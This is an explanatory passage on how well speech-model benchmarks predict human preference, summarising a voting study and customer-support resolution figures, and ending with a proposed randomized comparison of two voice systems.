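In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) compared older models' benchmark scores with human votes. They collected 7,500 votes from 484 paid participants, who asked spoken questions of their own choosing and compared written answers from six systems. They also scored the models on twenty existing speech benchmarks. No benchmark had a rank correlation with the votes above 0.33, and all the scores together explained about 30% of the variation in preference. For text chatbots, they cite correlations above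 0.8 between popular benchmarks and human votes.

Only two of the twenty benchmarks correlated significantly and positively with voter preference. One tested speech comprehension. The other asked models to guess a speaker's age, and every model scored below chance, so skill at judging age can't explain the correlation. With only six systems, a correlation is significant only if the benchmark ranks them almost exactly as voters do, so the study can't rule out moderate relationships.

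The voters' favorite was a pipeline of Whisper and Llama 3, ahead of GPT-4o. Li, Held and colleagues estimate that in 77% of the queries, people spoke for convenience and their voice added nothing to the words. In a sample of explanations for the votes, 31% mentioned the level of detail, 24% helpfulness and 11% accuracy. Participants read the answers, so the study didn't test how a spoken reply should sound, but it suggests that most everyday questions are text-sufficient in Billa's sense.

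Evidence from real customers is much thinner. Riley reports figures from SpaceXSI, the maker of Grok Voice, which answers about 20,000 calls a day on the support line for the company's satellite internet service, Starlink, and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. The company gives no figure for another system on the same line, so it is unclear whether a system with a higher index score would resolve more calls. A resolved call also doesn't always mean a satisfied caller, since some people hang up because they have given up. To test whether a higher score means better results for customers, a business could send its calls at random to two systems with different scores and ask the customers a week later whether their problem was fixed.
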